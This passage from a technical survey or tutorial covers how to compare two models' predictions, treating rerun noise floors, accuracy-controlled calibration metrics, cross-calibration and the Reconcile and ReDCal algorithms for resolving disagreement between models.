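Subtracting the floor from a mean absolute difference can remove too much. If two models with this amount of noise truly differ by 0.03 on every input, the measured average is 0.034, and subtracting 0.023 leaves 0.011. Mean squared differences do not have this problem if the noise is independent between runs. In this example, the measured mean squared difference is 0.03² + 0.028² = 0.0017, and subtracting the floor of 0.0008 leaves 0.0009, the square of 0.03. If the two models have different amounts of noise, the evaluator should subtract the average of their mean squared floors.

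The choice of what to vary in the rerun depends on the question. To compare two finished models, the evaluator reruns each one with a different batch size, on different hardware or, if it samples its answers, with a different random seed. To compare two training methods, the evaluator has to retrain with new seeds, because single runs of the two methods may differ by chance. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Jiang and colleagues, for example, a flip rate of 30% between two methods would not show that the methods differ, because reordering the training data produced about the same rate.

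*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used retraining with new seeds as its control and found that the variation from training was about twice the error that papers usually quote. Retraining large models can take too much compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) instead uses the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single training run. This takes much less compute, but neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so they may differ less than separate runs.

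Some of the disagreement between training runs may be noise from the evaluation. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) labelled problems by difficulty, using 32 sampled answers to each. Disagreement, measured as 1 minus the overlap between two sets of labels, was 0.249 between separately trained models and 0.202 between two evaluations of the same model, or 81% as much. With 128 answers per problem, the disagreement between two evaluations of the same model fell to 0.123.

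### Measured noise floors

A trained model can give different outputs for the same input even if it does not sample its answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many inputs the computer processes together.

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured how many answers such effects change in Clef and in Clef-flash, a smaller model with 9 billion parameters. They used 2,400 questions and several programs for running the models, including llama.cpp and vLLM:

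| What changed between the two runs | Clef-flash, answers changed | Clef, answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit model | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit model | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit model | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit model | 20 | 22 |
| Program running the 16-bit model | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
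| Compression to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

The changes from 4-bit compression clearly exceeded every noise floor. For 8 bits, the conclusion depends on which floor one uses. One 8-bit copy of Clef-flash changed 21 answers, hardly more than the 20 that changed when the researchers restarted the 4-bit copy. But the 8-bit copy ran in llama.cpp, where a restart changed nothing, so restart noise cannot explain those changes. The other 8-bit copy ran in vLLM and changed 51 answers, while restarting it changed 5. The difference was 1.92 percentage points, with an interval from 1.33 to 2.50. Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted that this copy would stay within restart noise.

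A single rerun can underestimate the noise floor. When Khan and Tiwari started the 4-bit copy of Clef a third time, its answers differed from the second run's on 4 questions and from the first run's on 22. They recommend rerunning a model several times and reporting the largest difference. When they changed the batch size and the order of the inputs for the 32-bit version of Laya, none of its 2,294 answers changed. Their floors come from one machine and two related models, so other systems need their own measurements.

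Probabilities need a separate noise floor from labels. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and ran them under different conditions. Exact reruns gave identical outputs. Changing the batch size changed no labels with 32-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers it shifted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points and changed some labels, mostly where the leading classes were nearly tied.

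Differences in how inputs are prepared can affect a model's outputs more than any rounding does. Programs often add blank tokens, called padding, so that all texts in a batch have the same length. In some of the GPT-2 classifiers that Kasa and colleagues tested, extra padding at the start shifted the position numbers of the real words, and about one label in five changed. The evaluator should prevent such changes to the input rather than subtract their effects as noise.

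Clef and Clef-flash disagree far more than their noise floors can explain. On the full set of 31,275 questions, their accuracies were 83.7% and 82.2%, and their ECEs were 0.025 and 0.036. Changing the program or the batch size altered at most 0.5% of either model's answers, but the two models gave different answers to 13.3% of the questions.

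## Comparing calibration on matched examples

In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, Clef had a lower ECE than Clef-flash, which suggests that Clef is better calibrated. But Clef was also more accurate, and a difference in accuracy can produce a difference in ECE by itself. ECE also doesn't show how much the two models disagree. Two models can give the same answers with differently calibrated confidence, or both be perfectly calibrated and disagree on half of the inputs, as in the two-feature example.

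### How accuracy changes ECE

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q and is right on a fraction a of the inputs, with a below q. All its answers fall in one bin, so

ECE = q − a

If two models always have a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.3 and 0.1. The more accurate model scores better, although both assign the same confidence to every input. The Brier score on correctness also favors the more accurate model. For confidence q and accuracy a, it equals q² + a(1 − 2q), which is 0.33 for the first model and 0.17 for the second.

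Yang, Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*. Suppose two models have the same distribution of confidence on their right answers, with mean r, and the same distribution on their wrong answers, with mean w. If both are overconfident in every bin, ECE is simply mean confidence minus accuracy:

ECE = ar + (1 − a)w − a = w − a(1 − r + w)

For an overconfident model with r = 0.9 and w = 0.7, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers ECE by 0.008. Clef's accuracy was 1.5 points higher than Clef-flash's, which would lower its ECE by 0.012 if both models were overconfident. The actual difference was 0.011. For underconfident models, extra accuracy raises ECE.

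Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in eight pairs of language models on five test sets. Across the 40 combinations, the differences in ECE and accuracy had a correlation of −0.67, so the more accurate model usually had the lower ECE.

The ordinary ECE still ranks the two models above correctly for someone who reads a confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right, since that reading is off by 30 points with the first model and by 10 with the second. ECE is misleading only as evidence that the second model is better at judging its own answers, because neither model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones at all.

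### Three ways to control for accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose accuracy-controlled evaluation, which recalculates calibration scores in three ways.

The instance-aligned view keeps only the inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. The two models then have the same accuracy:

accuracy = both right / (both right + both wrong)

In their data, this kept a median of 78% of the inputs and never less than 55%.

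The distribution-aligned view keeps every input but changes how much each answer counts. If model A has accuracy a and the less accurate model B has accuracy b, then each of A's answers gets the weight

b / a if it is right, and (1 − b) / (1 − a) if it is wrong

For accuracies of 80% and 60%, the weights are 0.75 and 2, so 100 of A's answers count as 60 right ones and 40 wrong ones. ECE then uses the weighted accuracy and confidence in each bin, where bin m has total weight Wₘ and all the bins together have W:

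weighted ECE = Σₘ (Wₘ / W) × |weighted accₘ − weighted confₘ|

For the two models whose confidence is always 0.9, this raises the more accurate model's ECE from 0.1 to 0.3, the same as the other's.

The candidate-aligned view puts both models' answers to a question into a pool and asks each model how likely each pooled answer is to be correct. If e is that probability, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the pools contain N answers in total, then

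candidate-aligned Brier score = (1/N) Σ (e − y)²

The corresponding ECE bins the values of e. Both models now give probabilities for the same events, so neither gains from having produced more right answers. The pool can also be used to check whether a model favours its own answers over better ones. But judging a given answer is a different task from producing one, and a model may be well calibrated on only one of them.

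### How often the ranking changes

Three of the eight pairs were a small and a large model from one family: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 or GPT-OSS. The other five compared a model with itself at two reasoning settings, using three sizes of Qwen3 and two of GPT-OSS. Two test sets, FreshQA and TriviaQA, contain factual questions, and the other three, GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro, test reasoning. Yang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways:

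- the model stated a number from 0 to 100 for its answer;
- the model judged whether its answer was true, and its probability for "true" was the confidence;
- the model answered ten times, and the share of answers matching the first was the confidence.

A ranking reversal occurs when the model with the better ordinary score has the worse score after accuracy control. For the small and large models, between 0% and 53% of rankings reversed, depending on the view, the score and the type of confidence. For the reasoning settings, the highest rate was 65%, in the candidate-aligned view with confidence from repeated answers. Reversals were much less common when the two accuracies were within 10 percentage points of each other.

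Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA is a typical reversal. The small model was right on 41.4% of the questions and the large one on 71.7%. These are the ECEs for stated confidence:

| Calculation | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECE | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The large model has a much lower ordinary ECE, but it is slightly worse in the instance-aligned view, clearly worse in the distribution-aligned view, and still better in the candidate-aligned view.

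Many of the reversals could be due to chance. Of 720 comparisons, 265 reversed, but only 122 of those stayed reversed in at least 95% of the paired bootstrap samples. For ECE, 86 of the 120 combinations of models, test set and type of confidence had a reversal in at least one view. Only 31 did when the 95% intervals before and after accuracy control both had to exclude zero.

Yang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution-aligned score by default, because it uses the whole test set, and checking it against the instance-aligned score. The two scores agreed in 79% of cases on whether the ranking reversed. They treat the candidate-aligned score as a diagnostic. They tested only open models and have not shown that the controlled rankings predict anything practical, such as which model better decides when not to answer. The weighting can also make a few answers dominate. In the worst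 case, the weighted data were only as informative as 14% of the original sample.

### Selecting by outcome

Both recommended views select or weight answers by whether they are correct, which can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated.

Suppose model A always has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, while model B always has a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated on the full set of inputs. The distribution-aligned view lowers A's accuracy to 60% but leaves its confidence at 0.8, so A's ECE becomes 0.2 while B's stays at 0. Under the instance-aligned view, if the two models' errors are independent, both are right on 48% of the inputs and both are wrong on 8%, so their accuracy on these retained inputs is 86%. That is 0.06 above A's confidence and 0.26 above B's, so the two views rank the models' calibration in opposite orders.

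Weather and economic forecasters know this problem as the forecaster's dilemma. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part exactly, and a second deliberately added 2.5 to it. Their average errors were 0.64 and 2.51, but on the largest 5% of observations they were 1.35 and 1.16, so the second forecaster seemed better. Those observations were large partly because the noise was high, which nobody could have predicted. *Beyond the record* (2026) describes the same effect for AI weather models, where even an ideal forecast seems to underpredict extremes if the evaluator selects cases with extreme outcomes.

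Grouping by forecast does not cause this distortion, because calibration concerns the outcomes that follow a given forecast. Lerch and colleagues therefore advise against splitting cases by outcome, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by their value and averaging the outcomes in each group, as an ordinary reliability diagram does.

In the TriviaQA example, the retained share and the two accuracies show which questions the instance-aligned view removed. Only the large model was right on about 31.7% of all questions, and only the small model on about 1.4%. Removing both groups lowered the large model's accuracy from 71.7% to about 60% and raised the small model's from 41.4% to the same level. Much of the change in the ranking may therefore come from discarding the questions that only the large model got right.

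The instance-aligned data is more useful when split into inputs that both models get right and inputs that both get wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that if one model is more confident than the other on the inputs both get wrong, this is a sign of overconfidence that its good overall score may hide. But a model that is less confident about everything will also look better on these inputs, so the evaluator should also compare confidence on the inputs that both get right.

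### The views on the photo-and-sketch example

In the photo-and-sketch example, models A and B are both perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, but are confident on opposite types of picture. Suppose that within each type, whether A is right is independent of whether B is. On the 100 photos, both are right on 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. The sketches give the same figures, so the instance-aligned view keeps 116 of the 200 pictures:

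| Retained pictures | Both right | Accuracy | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 photos | 54 | 0.931 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 58 sketches | 54 | 0.931 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Each model's confidence is 0.031 too low on one half of these pictures and 0.331 too low on the other half, so both models have an ECE of 0.181 instead of 0.

The models look underconfident because of how the pictures were selected. With two classes, the retained pictures are those on which the models give the same answer. When two fairly reliable models agree, their answer is more likely to be right, so accuracy rises from 75% to 93% while the confidences stay the same. If both models were usually wrong, the selection could lower accuracy and make the models look overconfident.

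The models tie because the evaluator uses the pairing to choose the pictures but then bins each model's confidences separately, which discards it. Each model gives 58 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 58 a confidence of 0.6, and 54 answers in each group are right. The calculation never compares the two models' confidences for the same picture, which differ by 0.3 on all 116 pictures.

The two models have the same ECE in every view. In the distribution-aligned view, both keep an ECE of 0 because their equal accuracies make every weight 1. In the candidate-aligned view, both have an ECE of 0.074 if the pool contains only the answers that the models gave. The option that A rejects then enters the pool only when B chooses it, and it is more likely to be right when B chooses it. On sketches, A gives these options a probability of 0.4, but 86% of them are correct. If the pool always contains both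 "cat" and "dog", both models have an ECE of 0.

### Matching by difficulty

An evaluator can group questions by their difficulty for other models, which avoids selecting on the two models' own results. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) used this method to compare the same models answering questions in English and in 16 African languages. The models were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English.

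Across all the questions, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions to match accuracy between the languages, the gap reversed. ECE was then 0.09 lower in the African languages, because the models gave confident wrong answers to many of those English questions.

Grimbly also compared how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The error-detection AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Randomly discarding right English answers until the accuracies matched did not change this gap, because AUROC, unlike ECE, does not depend on the proportion of right answers. But keeping only the hardest English questions brought the gap close to zero, because confidence separated right from wrong answers poorly on those questions too.

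Grimbly then sorted the questions into ten difficulty levels, based on how often up to 5,226 other models got the English versions wrong, and compared the languages within each level. Between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap remained, depending on the details of the method. Accuracy in the African languages was still lower at almost every level, so the remaining gap could reflect either weaker confidence or questions that translation had made harder. Grimbly recommends reporting the raw and adjusted gaps together and stating which questions and difficulty score were used.

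### Rankings that change with the bins

The ranking of two models can also depend on the number of bins, even without any accuracy control. Lu, Hartline and colleagues (2025), in *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts*, trace this to the chance gaps that inflate ECE on small samples. Suppose 10,000 events have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 bins of equal width, a forecaster who reports every probability exactly has a measured ECE of about 0.031, because each bin holds only 100 forecasts. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets a better score, about 0.003, because all 10,000 forecasts fall in one bin, even though those forecasts don't distinguish one event from another.

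Lu and colleagues propose a measure whose expected value is lowest for honest probabilities. It sorts the n probabilities p for one class into bins of equal size, adds up the signed errors in each bin, and squares each total:

(1/n²) Σ over bins [ Σ in the bin of (p − y) ]²

Here y is 1 if the input belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and the final score is the average over classes. If every p is the true probability, the errors are independent and have mean zero, so the product of any two different errors has an expected value of zero. Only the squared errors contribute to the expected score, which is the sum of p(1 − p) divided by n², regardless of the number of bins.

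They tested checkpoints of six image networks on CIFAR-100. The more accurate checkpoints had lower ECE with 2,000 bins but higher ECE with 20. The new measure ranked the checkpoints more consistently, but it does not control for accuracy. For perfectly calibrated models, it is proportional to the expected Brier score, so by design it gives a better score to the more informative of two such models.

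### Conditional kernel calibration error

ECE also depends on how often a model makes each prediction, because it weights the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin by the number of inputs there. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) proposes the conditional kernel calibration error to reduce this dependence.

The method checks whether the whole probability vector is calibrated by comparing each vector with how often the classes occur when the model returns it. It uses inputs with similar vectors rather than bins, and measures the similarity with a function called a kernel.

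The method represents the actual frequencies by one operator and the predicted probabilities by another. An operator here is a rule that takes a predicted vector and returns a distribution over the classes. The calibration error is the squared size of the difference between the two operators:

CKCE = ‖C(true class given prediction) − C(predicted distribution given prediction)‖²

When there are only a few possible predictions, the operators are tables of probabilities, and the squared size is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.3 on some inputs and 0.6 on the rest, and the event happens half the time in both groups. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1. If 90% of the inputs get 0.3, the average gap is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19, but if only 10% do, it is 0.11. With a kernel that treats only identical predictions as similar, the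 conditional kernel calibration error is 2 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.1² = 0.10 in both cases. (Each gap counts twice, once for the event and once for its opposite.)

Moskvichev and Sejdinovic tested how reliably their measure ranks models on small samples. They used three networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a fourth model that gave all ten classes the same probability. On the full test set of 10,000 images, their measure, ECE and an older kernel measure all gave the same ranking, with the fourth model first. On 1,000 random samples of 500 images each, their measure reproduced the full ranking in 700 samples, while the older kernel measure failed in nearly half.

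In a simulation, they changed how common different inputs were without changing the probability of the event for any input. Their measure stayed constant, while the other two varied widely. They also made ImageNet photographs up to 50% darker or brighter. Their measure always ranked a Vision Transformer as better calibrated than a ResNet, while the older kernel measure's ranking changed with the brightness. The brightness test is weaker evidence, because changing the brightness may change a network's true calibration.

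Ignoring how often a model makes each prediction can also be a drawback. In the simple two-prediction case, a gap on one input in a thousand, which users will rarely encounter, counts as much as the same gap on all the others. The measure also still depends on accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, and each model predicts both and is equally accurate whichever it predicts. For the two models that always have a confidence of 0.9 and are right on 80% and 60% of the inputs, the same calculation then gives 0.04 and 0.36.

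The conditional kernel calibration error also scores one model at a time, from that model's probability vectors and the true classes. It is 0 for both models in the photo-and-sketch example when cats and dogs are equally common and equally hard within each type.

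## Which model to believe where two disagree

In Blagojevich and Sunderland's tests, Clef and Clef-flash gave different answers to 13.3% of the questions. This flip rate does not show which model was right. An evaluator needs labels to decide which model to believe, but only for the disputed inputs.

### Labels on the disputed inputs

When two models predict the same class for an input, they are both right or both wrong, so the input does not affect the difference in their accuracy. Clef and Clef-flash disagreed on about 4,160 of 31,275 questions. Labels for those questions would be enough to calculate the exact difference in accuracy over the whole set.

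The same is true of the Brier score for a fixed event. Let x and y be the models' probabilities for the event on an input, and let z be 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The difference between the squared errors is

(x − z)² − (y − z)² = (x − y)(x + y − 2z)

The difference between two models' Brier scores is zero on inputs where they give the same probability. On a group of inputs where model A gives 0.7 and model B gives 0.3, A has the lower Brier score if the event happens more than half the time, and B does if it happens less than half the time.

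Sometimes the labels show that one model is more accurate on some inputs and the other is more accurate on others. In the photo-and-sketch example, model A makes 10 errors on the photos and model B makes 40. Where they give different answers on a photo, A is right between 80% and 100% of the time, depending on how many errors they share. B has the same advantage on sketches. Believing the more confident model on each picture gives 180 correct answers out of 200, compared with 150 for either model alone.

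An overall score would not show this, since both models have the same accuracy and Brier score. A calibration score is an even worse guide to which forecaster has more information, because a forecaster can always make that score arbitrarily small, as Foster and Hart (2022) point out in *Calibeating*. They recommend the Brier score, which also measures how well the forecasts sort cases into likely and unlikely ones.

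### Checking both forecasts at once

Ordinary calibration groups the inputs by one model's probability. Cross-calibration groups them by both models' probabilities. Model A is cross-calibrated with respect to model B if, for every pair of values x and y that occurs,

P(event | A gives x and B gives y) = x

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, introduced the test with an example. Suppose one expert forecasts a 40% chance that unemployment will rise, and another forecasts a 30% chance for the same periods. Unemployment cannot rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if the experts disagree like this often enough, at least one fails the test. Two models can therefore both pass only if they nearly always agree.

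Feinberg and Stewart wanted a test that ignorant forecasters could not cheat. Earlier work had shown that someone who knows nothing about the process can pass the ordinary calibration test by randomising their forecasts. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass the cross-calibration test in the long run, while an ignorant forecaster tested beside that expert fails for all but a small set of possible processes. In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Strähl and Ziegel (2015) extended the idea to forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, developed statistical tests for it and applied them to the Bank of England's inflation forecasts.

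In the two-feature example, both models are calibrated, but neither is cross-calibrated. Where one gives 0.7 and the other gives 0.3, the event happens half the time, so both are off by 0.2 and neither deserves more belief. They are also off by 0.2 where they agree, because the event rate is 0.9 where both give 0.7 and 0.1 where both give 0.3.

An evaluator with enough labels can replace each pair of probabilities with the event rate for that pair. Each model alone has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while the combined forecast scores 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.17.

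Part of this gain does not require labels. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use the same identity that gave the gap between the two Oklahoma City temperature forecasts:

Brier score of the average forecast = average Brier score − (mean squared gap) / 4

The mean squared gap in the two-feature example is 0.08, and averaging the two models' probabilities lowers the score by a quarter of that, from 0.21 to 0.19. The evaluator needs labels to lower it further to 0.17, because averaging doesn't change the probabilities where the models agree.

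### The Reconcile algorithm

Cross-calibration needs enough inputs for every pair of probabilities, and with ten bins per model there are 100 pairs. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, propose an algorithm called Reconcile that uses only two groups at a time. The user chooses the gap ε above which two probabilities count as disagreeing, and the share α of inputs on which some disagreement is tolerable. The algorithm then works like this:

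1. Find the inputs on which the two models' probabilities differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than a share α of all inputs.
2. Split them into the inputs where A's probability is higher and those where B's is higher.
3. In each group, subtract each model's average probability from the event rate. Of the four resulting errors, choose the one with the largest value of (group's share of inputs) × (error)².
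4. Add that error to the model's probability on every input in the group, so that its average there matches the event rate.
5. Go back to step 1 with the corrected model.

Step 3 always has an error to correct. The larger group contains at least a share α/2 of the inputs, and the two models' averages on it differ by more than ε. The event rate cannot be within ε/2 of both averages, so at least one model is off by ε/2 or more. Correcting an error of size Δ on a share μ of the inputs lowers the model's Brier score by μΔ², which here is at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8. The algorithm also rounds its corrections, which reduces this improvement by at most half.

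A Brier score cannot fall below 0, so the process must end. If the models start with scores B₁ and B₂, it takes at most

16(B₁ + B₂) / (αε²)

rounds. At the end, the models differ by more than ε on less than a share α of the inputs, and neither has a worse Brier score than before. Two equally accurate models that disagree substantially can therefore always be improved.

With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, Reconcile takes four rounds on the two-feature example. The models disagree on two groups, each a quarter of the inputs. A gives 0.7 and B gives 0.3 on one group, and they give the reverse on the other. Each model is off by 0.2 on both groups, so each correction lowers one model's Brier score by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. After two corrections each, both models give 0.5 on all the disputed inputs and score 0.19. A score of 0.17 is possible, but Reconcile stops at 0.19 because the remaining errors are on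 inputs where the models agree. Roth and colleagues accept this limitation and promise only that the models will agree, not that they will be correct.

The guarantee also holds for new inputs if the evaluator runs Reconcile on enough labelled data that neither model saw in training. Bringing the disagreement below 2α requires a number of examples roughly proportional to 1/(α³ε²), whatever the models' complexity. Estimating the event rate in a single group that makes up a share α of the inputs takes about 1/(αε²). For α = 5%, the first requirement is about 400 times the second, ignoring logarithmic terms, though Roth and colleagues call the extra requirement remarkably small.

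In practice, Reconcile needs far fewer rounds than its theoretical limit. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models for five data sets, including COMPAS, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05. It always stopped within seven rounds, while the theoretical limits averaged about 2,800. In nearly all cases, no disagreements larger than ε remained.

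With more than two models, the result depends on the order in which the evaluator reconciles them. On a data set about incomes, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. Two teams that apply the same procedure to the same models could therefore end up with different predictions.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, show how much error can remain after models are brought into agreement. They applied a modified version of Reconcile to sets of 25 good models, starting with the pairs that disagreed most. Their corrections also moved a model partly towards the average of all the models, but the researchers kept a correction only if it improved the Brier score. On four data sets, the share of predictions differing by more than 0.05 fell by 91% to 99.8%.

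They also compared each final prediction with the outcomes of 30 similar people. The average error by this measure fell by only 1% to 5%, because the models shared many biases. When they also corrected each model against the outcomes of similar people, the error fell by 6% to 14%, but accuracy was slightly lower on all four data sets than when they simply averaged the original models.

### Close probabilities and different actions

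Two models that agree to within ε may still lead to opposite decisions. A doctor who treats patients with a risk above 0.5 would treat a patient if one model's estimate is 0.51, but not if the other's is 0.49.

Reconcile can even make decisions worse. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, prove this with two equally common kinds of patient. With one choice of numbers, their example looks like this:

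| Patient | Truly ill | Model A | Model B | Model A after Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | yes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Half of the patients are ill, but model A's probabilities average 0.40. Reconcile therefore adds 0.10 to both of A's probabilities, which makes A identical to B and lowers its Brier score from 0.3125 to 0.3025. Before the correction, a doctor using A would have treated neither patient and been wrong only about patient 2. After it, the doctor would treat patient 1 but not patient 2, and be wrong about both.

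Du and colleagues' algorithm, ReDCal, groups inputs by the actions that the two models' probabilities favour. It looks for a large group on which A's probabilities favour one action and B's favour another, ignoring inputs on which both models' predicted losses for the two actions are nearly equal. It then compares each model's predicted difference in loss between the two actions with the observed difference. It corrects the model whose prediction is further off, then adjusts that model again so that its average probabilities are right among the inputs on which they favour each action.

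In the example, the models lead to different actions only for patient 1. ReDCal lowers B's probability for that patient from 0.55 to 0, and a doctor using either model is then wrong only about patient 2. Neither model leads the doctor to treat patient 2, so ReDCal has no disagreement to correct and the error remains.

Du and colleagues prove that ReDCal improves the Brier score of any model it corrects, while decision losses rise by no more than an amount the user can make as small as they like. For any pair of different actions, the share of inputs on which the models still clearly conflict ends up below a chosen limit. Like Reconcile, ReDCal needs fresh labelled data, and the amount needed grows with the number of classes.

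ReDCal and Reconcile were tested on two ImageNet networks, with randomly generated losses, and on two networks that recognise seven skin diseases, where the decision was whether to treat. On new images, ReDCal reduced the losses from decisions more than Reconcile, which sometimes increased them, but Reconcile reduced the Brier score more. Which algorithm is better therefore depends on whether the user already knows what decisions the probabilities will be used for.

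### The probability of a single case

One philosophical objection to asking which model is right about one patient is that the patient either develops the disease or does not, and neither outcome can show that the risk was 0.7 rather than 0.3. We can observe only the rate in a group, and everyone belongs to many groups. For someone with u = 1 and v = 0 in the two-feature example, the rate is 70% among everyone with u = 1, 30% among everyone with v = 0 and 50% among everyone with both values. A third feature might divide the last group again.

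Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They usually raise it as an objection to defining probability as frequency, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations of probability face versions of it too.

*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) illustrates the problem with the case of Charles Shonubi, who was caught smuggling heroin at New York's JFK airport. The court had to estimate how much he had carried on eight suspected trips. A government statistician used data on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport during the same period. But Shonubi also belonged to two other groups, all smugglers caught anywhere and toll booth operators, and each group would have given a different estimate.

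Calibration does not show which model to believe on a particular input, because it is a property of groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that people who treat a calibrated score as an individual's probability do not justify the step from group to individual.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, distinguishes two ways of connecting individual risks and group rates. One starts from group rates and tries to derive individual risks, which leads to the reference class problem. The other starts from proposed individual risks and checks whether they fit the group rates. Roth and colleagues take the second approach. They agree that individual probabilities are unknowable. For example, past weather records could not distinguish a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain from one where half the days, chosen at random in advance, are certain to be wet.

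They reply that a large disagreement can still be tested. If model A's probabilities are well above model B's throughout a large group, the two models also predict different rates for the group. The observed rate cannot match both, whatever a single person's probability means. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, therefore separate the problem of estimating one person's probability from the problem that arises when a model makes many such predictions systematically.

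This answers the objection when the models disagree about many people, but not for the few on whom they still disagree at the end. Roth and colleagues imagine one such person, Kasey, who is in the remaining 1%. They suggest referring these cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is more favourable to Kasey. An institution can do this only because there are few such cases.

Those few people might all belong to the same minority. Behzad and colleagues prove that if one model is accurate for a minority group, reconciling a worse model with it brings the worse model close to that accuracy for the group. But the proof covers only groups that make up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population. With the settings in their experiments, this minimum is 97%, and even with ε = α = 0.01 it is 26%. For smaller groups, the evaluator has to check the outcomes directly.

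### Which uses need a paired comparison

Two calibrated models can serve equally well when someone needs only a total. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of 1,000 randomly chosen people from the two-feature example will have the event. Each model's probabilities add up to about 500, and each sum typically misses the true number by about 14 (√(1,000 × 0.21)). Combining the models would reduce this error only to 13. The hospital can use either model, even though their probabilities differ by 0.4 for half of the people.

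The models must be calibrated for the event itself. The spam filter described earlier has an ECE of 0, but its probabilities imply that 500 of 1,000 emails are spam when 600 actually are. ECE is more useful for forecasting the number of errors. In the photo-and-sketch example, both models' confidences correctly imply 50 errors on the 200 pictures.

The new cases must also resemble the test set. If all 1,000 people had u = 1 and v = 0, model A would predict 700 events and model B 300, and about 500 would happen.

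Choosing whom to treat is different, because it depends on which person gets which probability. Suppose a clinic can treat a quarter of the people in the two-feature example. With model A alone, it can only narrow the choice to those with u = 1, and 70% of the people it treats would have had the event. With model B alone, the percentage is the same but the group is different. With both models, the clinic can choose the people to whom both give 0.7, and 90% of them would have had the event.

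Chang and colleagues describe a real case involving three established risk scores for heart disease. Guidelines recommend aspirin for people at high risk but not at low risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. A clinic choosing between such scores should look at the outcomes of the patients on whom the scores disagree, as well as each score's calibration.

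Churn matters to a developer replacing a deployed model, even if neither model is better. The developer can count the changed predictions without labels, then label those cases to see whether the changes are improvements. In the 4-bit compression of Clef, almost equal numbers of answers became correct and became wrong, so the developer had no accuracy-based reason to accept 1,000 changed answers.

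Eaton and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes limit the changes in advance using only average errors. Suppose a team trains k models independently and combines them with the weights that minimise squared error. Let Rₖ be the expected error of such a combination. If the team repeats the whole process with k new models, the average of the old and new combinations is itself a combination of 2k models, so it cannot beat the best one. Putting this into the identity for averages gives

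expected mean squared gap ≤ 4(Rₖ − R₂ₖ)

If combining ten models gives an error of 0.170 and combining twenty gives 0.168, two independent combinations of ten typically differ by at most about 0.09 (√0.008). Calculating this limit doesn't require comparing the two combinations' outputs on the same inputs, but it requires the error of the larger combination. It applies only to models from the same training procedure, so a developer switching to an unrelated model still has to compare the old and new models directly.

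Setting a threshold for human review combines both kinds of use. One model's histogram shows how many cases will fall below the threshold, and its reliability diagram shows how accurate the accepted answers will be, which is enough to plan the number of reviewers. In the photo-and-sketch example, either model sends 100 pictures to a person if the threshold is 0.8, but model A sends the sketches and model B sends the photos. If the reviewers are much better at judging sketches, the choice of model matters, and only a comparison on the same pictures shows this difference between the models.

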